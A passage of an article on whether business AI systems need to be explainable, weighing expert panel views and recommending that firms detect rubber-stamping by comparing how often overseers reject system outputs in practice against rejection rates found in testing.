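On the other side, Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo called AI explainability "a fallacy", saying the systems have become about as complex as the human brain. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki accepted that a system's behaviour can sometimes be described clearly, but said many modern systems are too complex for that. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thought that an overseer who does not understand a system will struggle to correct it, but also that explanation is sometimes impossible, and that strong oversight and knowledge of the field are then needed instead.

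A vote by 30 invited experts is not evidence about what happens in offices, and the panellists did not all mean the same thing by explainability. Walsh's objection counts against a complete account of how a model works, but has little force against a record of how often the model is wrong, which an overseer can use however complex the model is. Gupta's warning is sound, but an explanation does not remove the danger. In the used-car experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people who saw explanations still abandoned correct answers to follow wrong advice. Both camps should worry about a remark by Douglas Hamilton of the Nasdaq stock exchange, who said that people want satisfying explanations that match their gut feeling or expertise, and that these differ from the computational explanations AI systems often give.

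David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank gave the most useful answer when he proposed specifying what needs explaining, to whom, and for what purpose. Oversight can replace most explanation of the wholesaler's cash forecast, because managers can soon check the forecast against the bank statement. An assessor of goodwill payments at BMW can judge only the model's reasons, so she needs either an accurate explanation of them or a model simple enough to read.

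In line with that distinction, the article recommends requiring explanations for outputs such as a surprising medical diagnosis, and reviewing explanations less often for stock levels or price recommendations. It also recommends that overseers understand how the system tends to fail, as well as knowing the business. To detect rubber-stamping, it suggests comparing how often people reject the system's output in practice with how often they rejected it in testing.

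Suppose testers found 8 wrong recommendations in every 100, and the finance manager now rejects 1 in 100. If the system has not improved since the tests, she is missing at least 7 wrong recommendations in every 100. Her company can discover this by comparing the two counts, without asking her whether she feels she understands the system.
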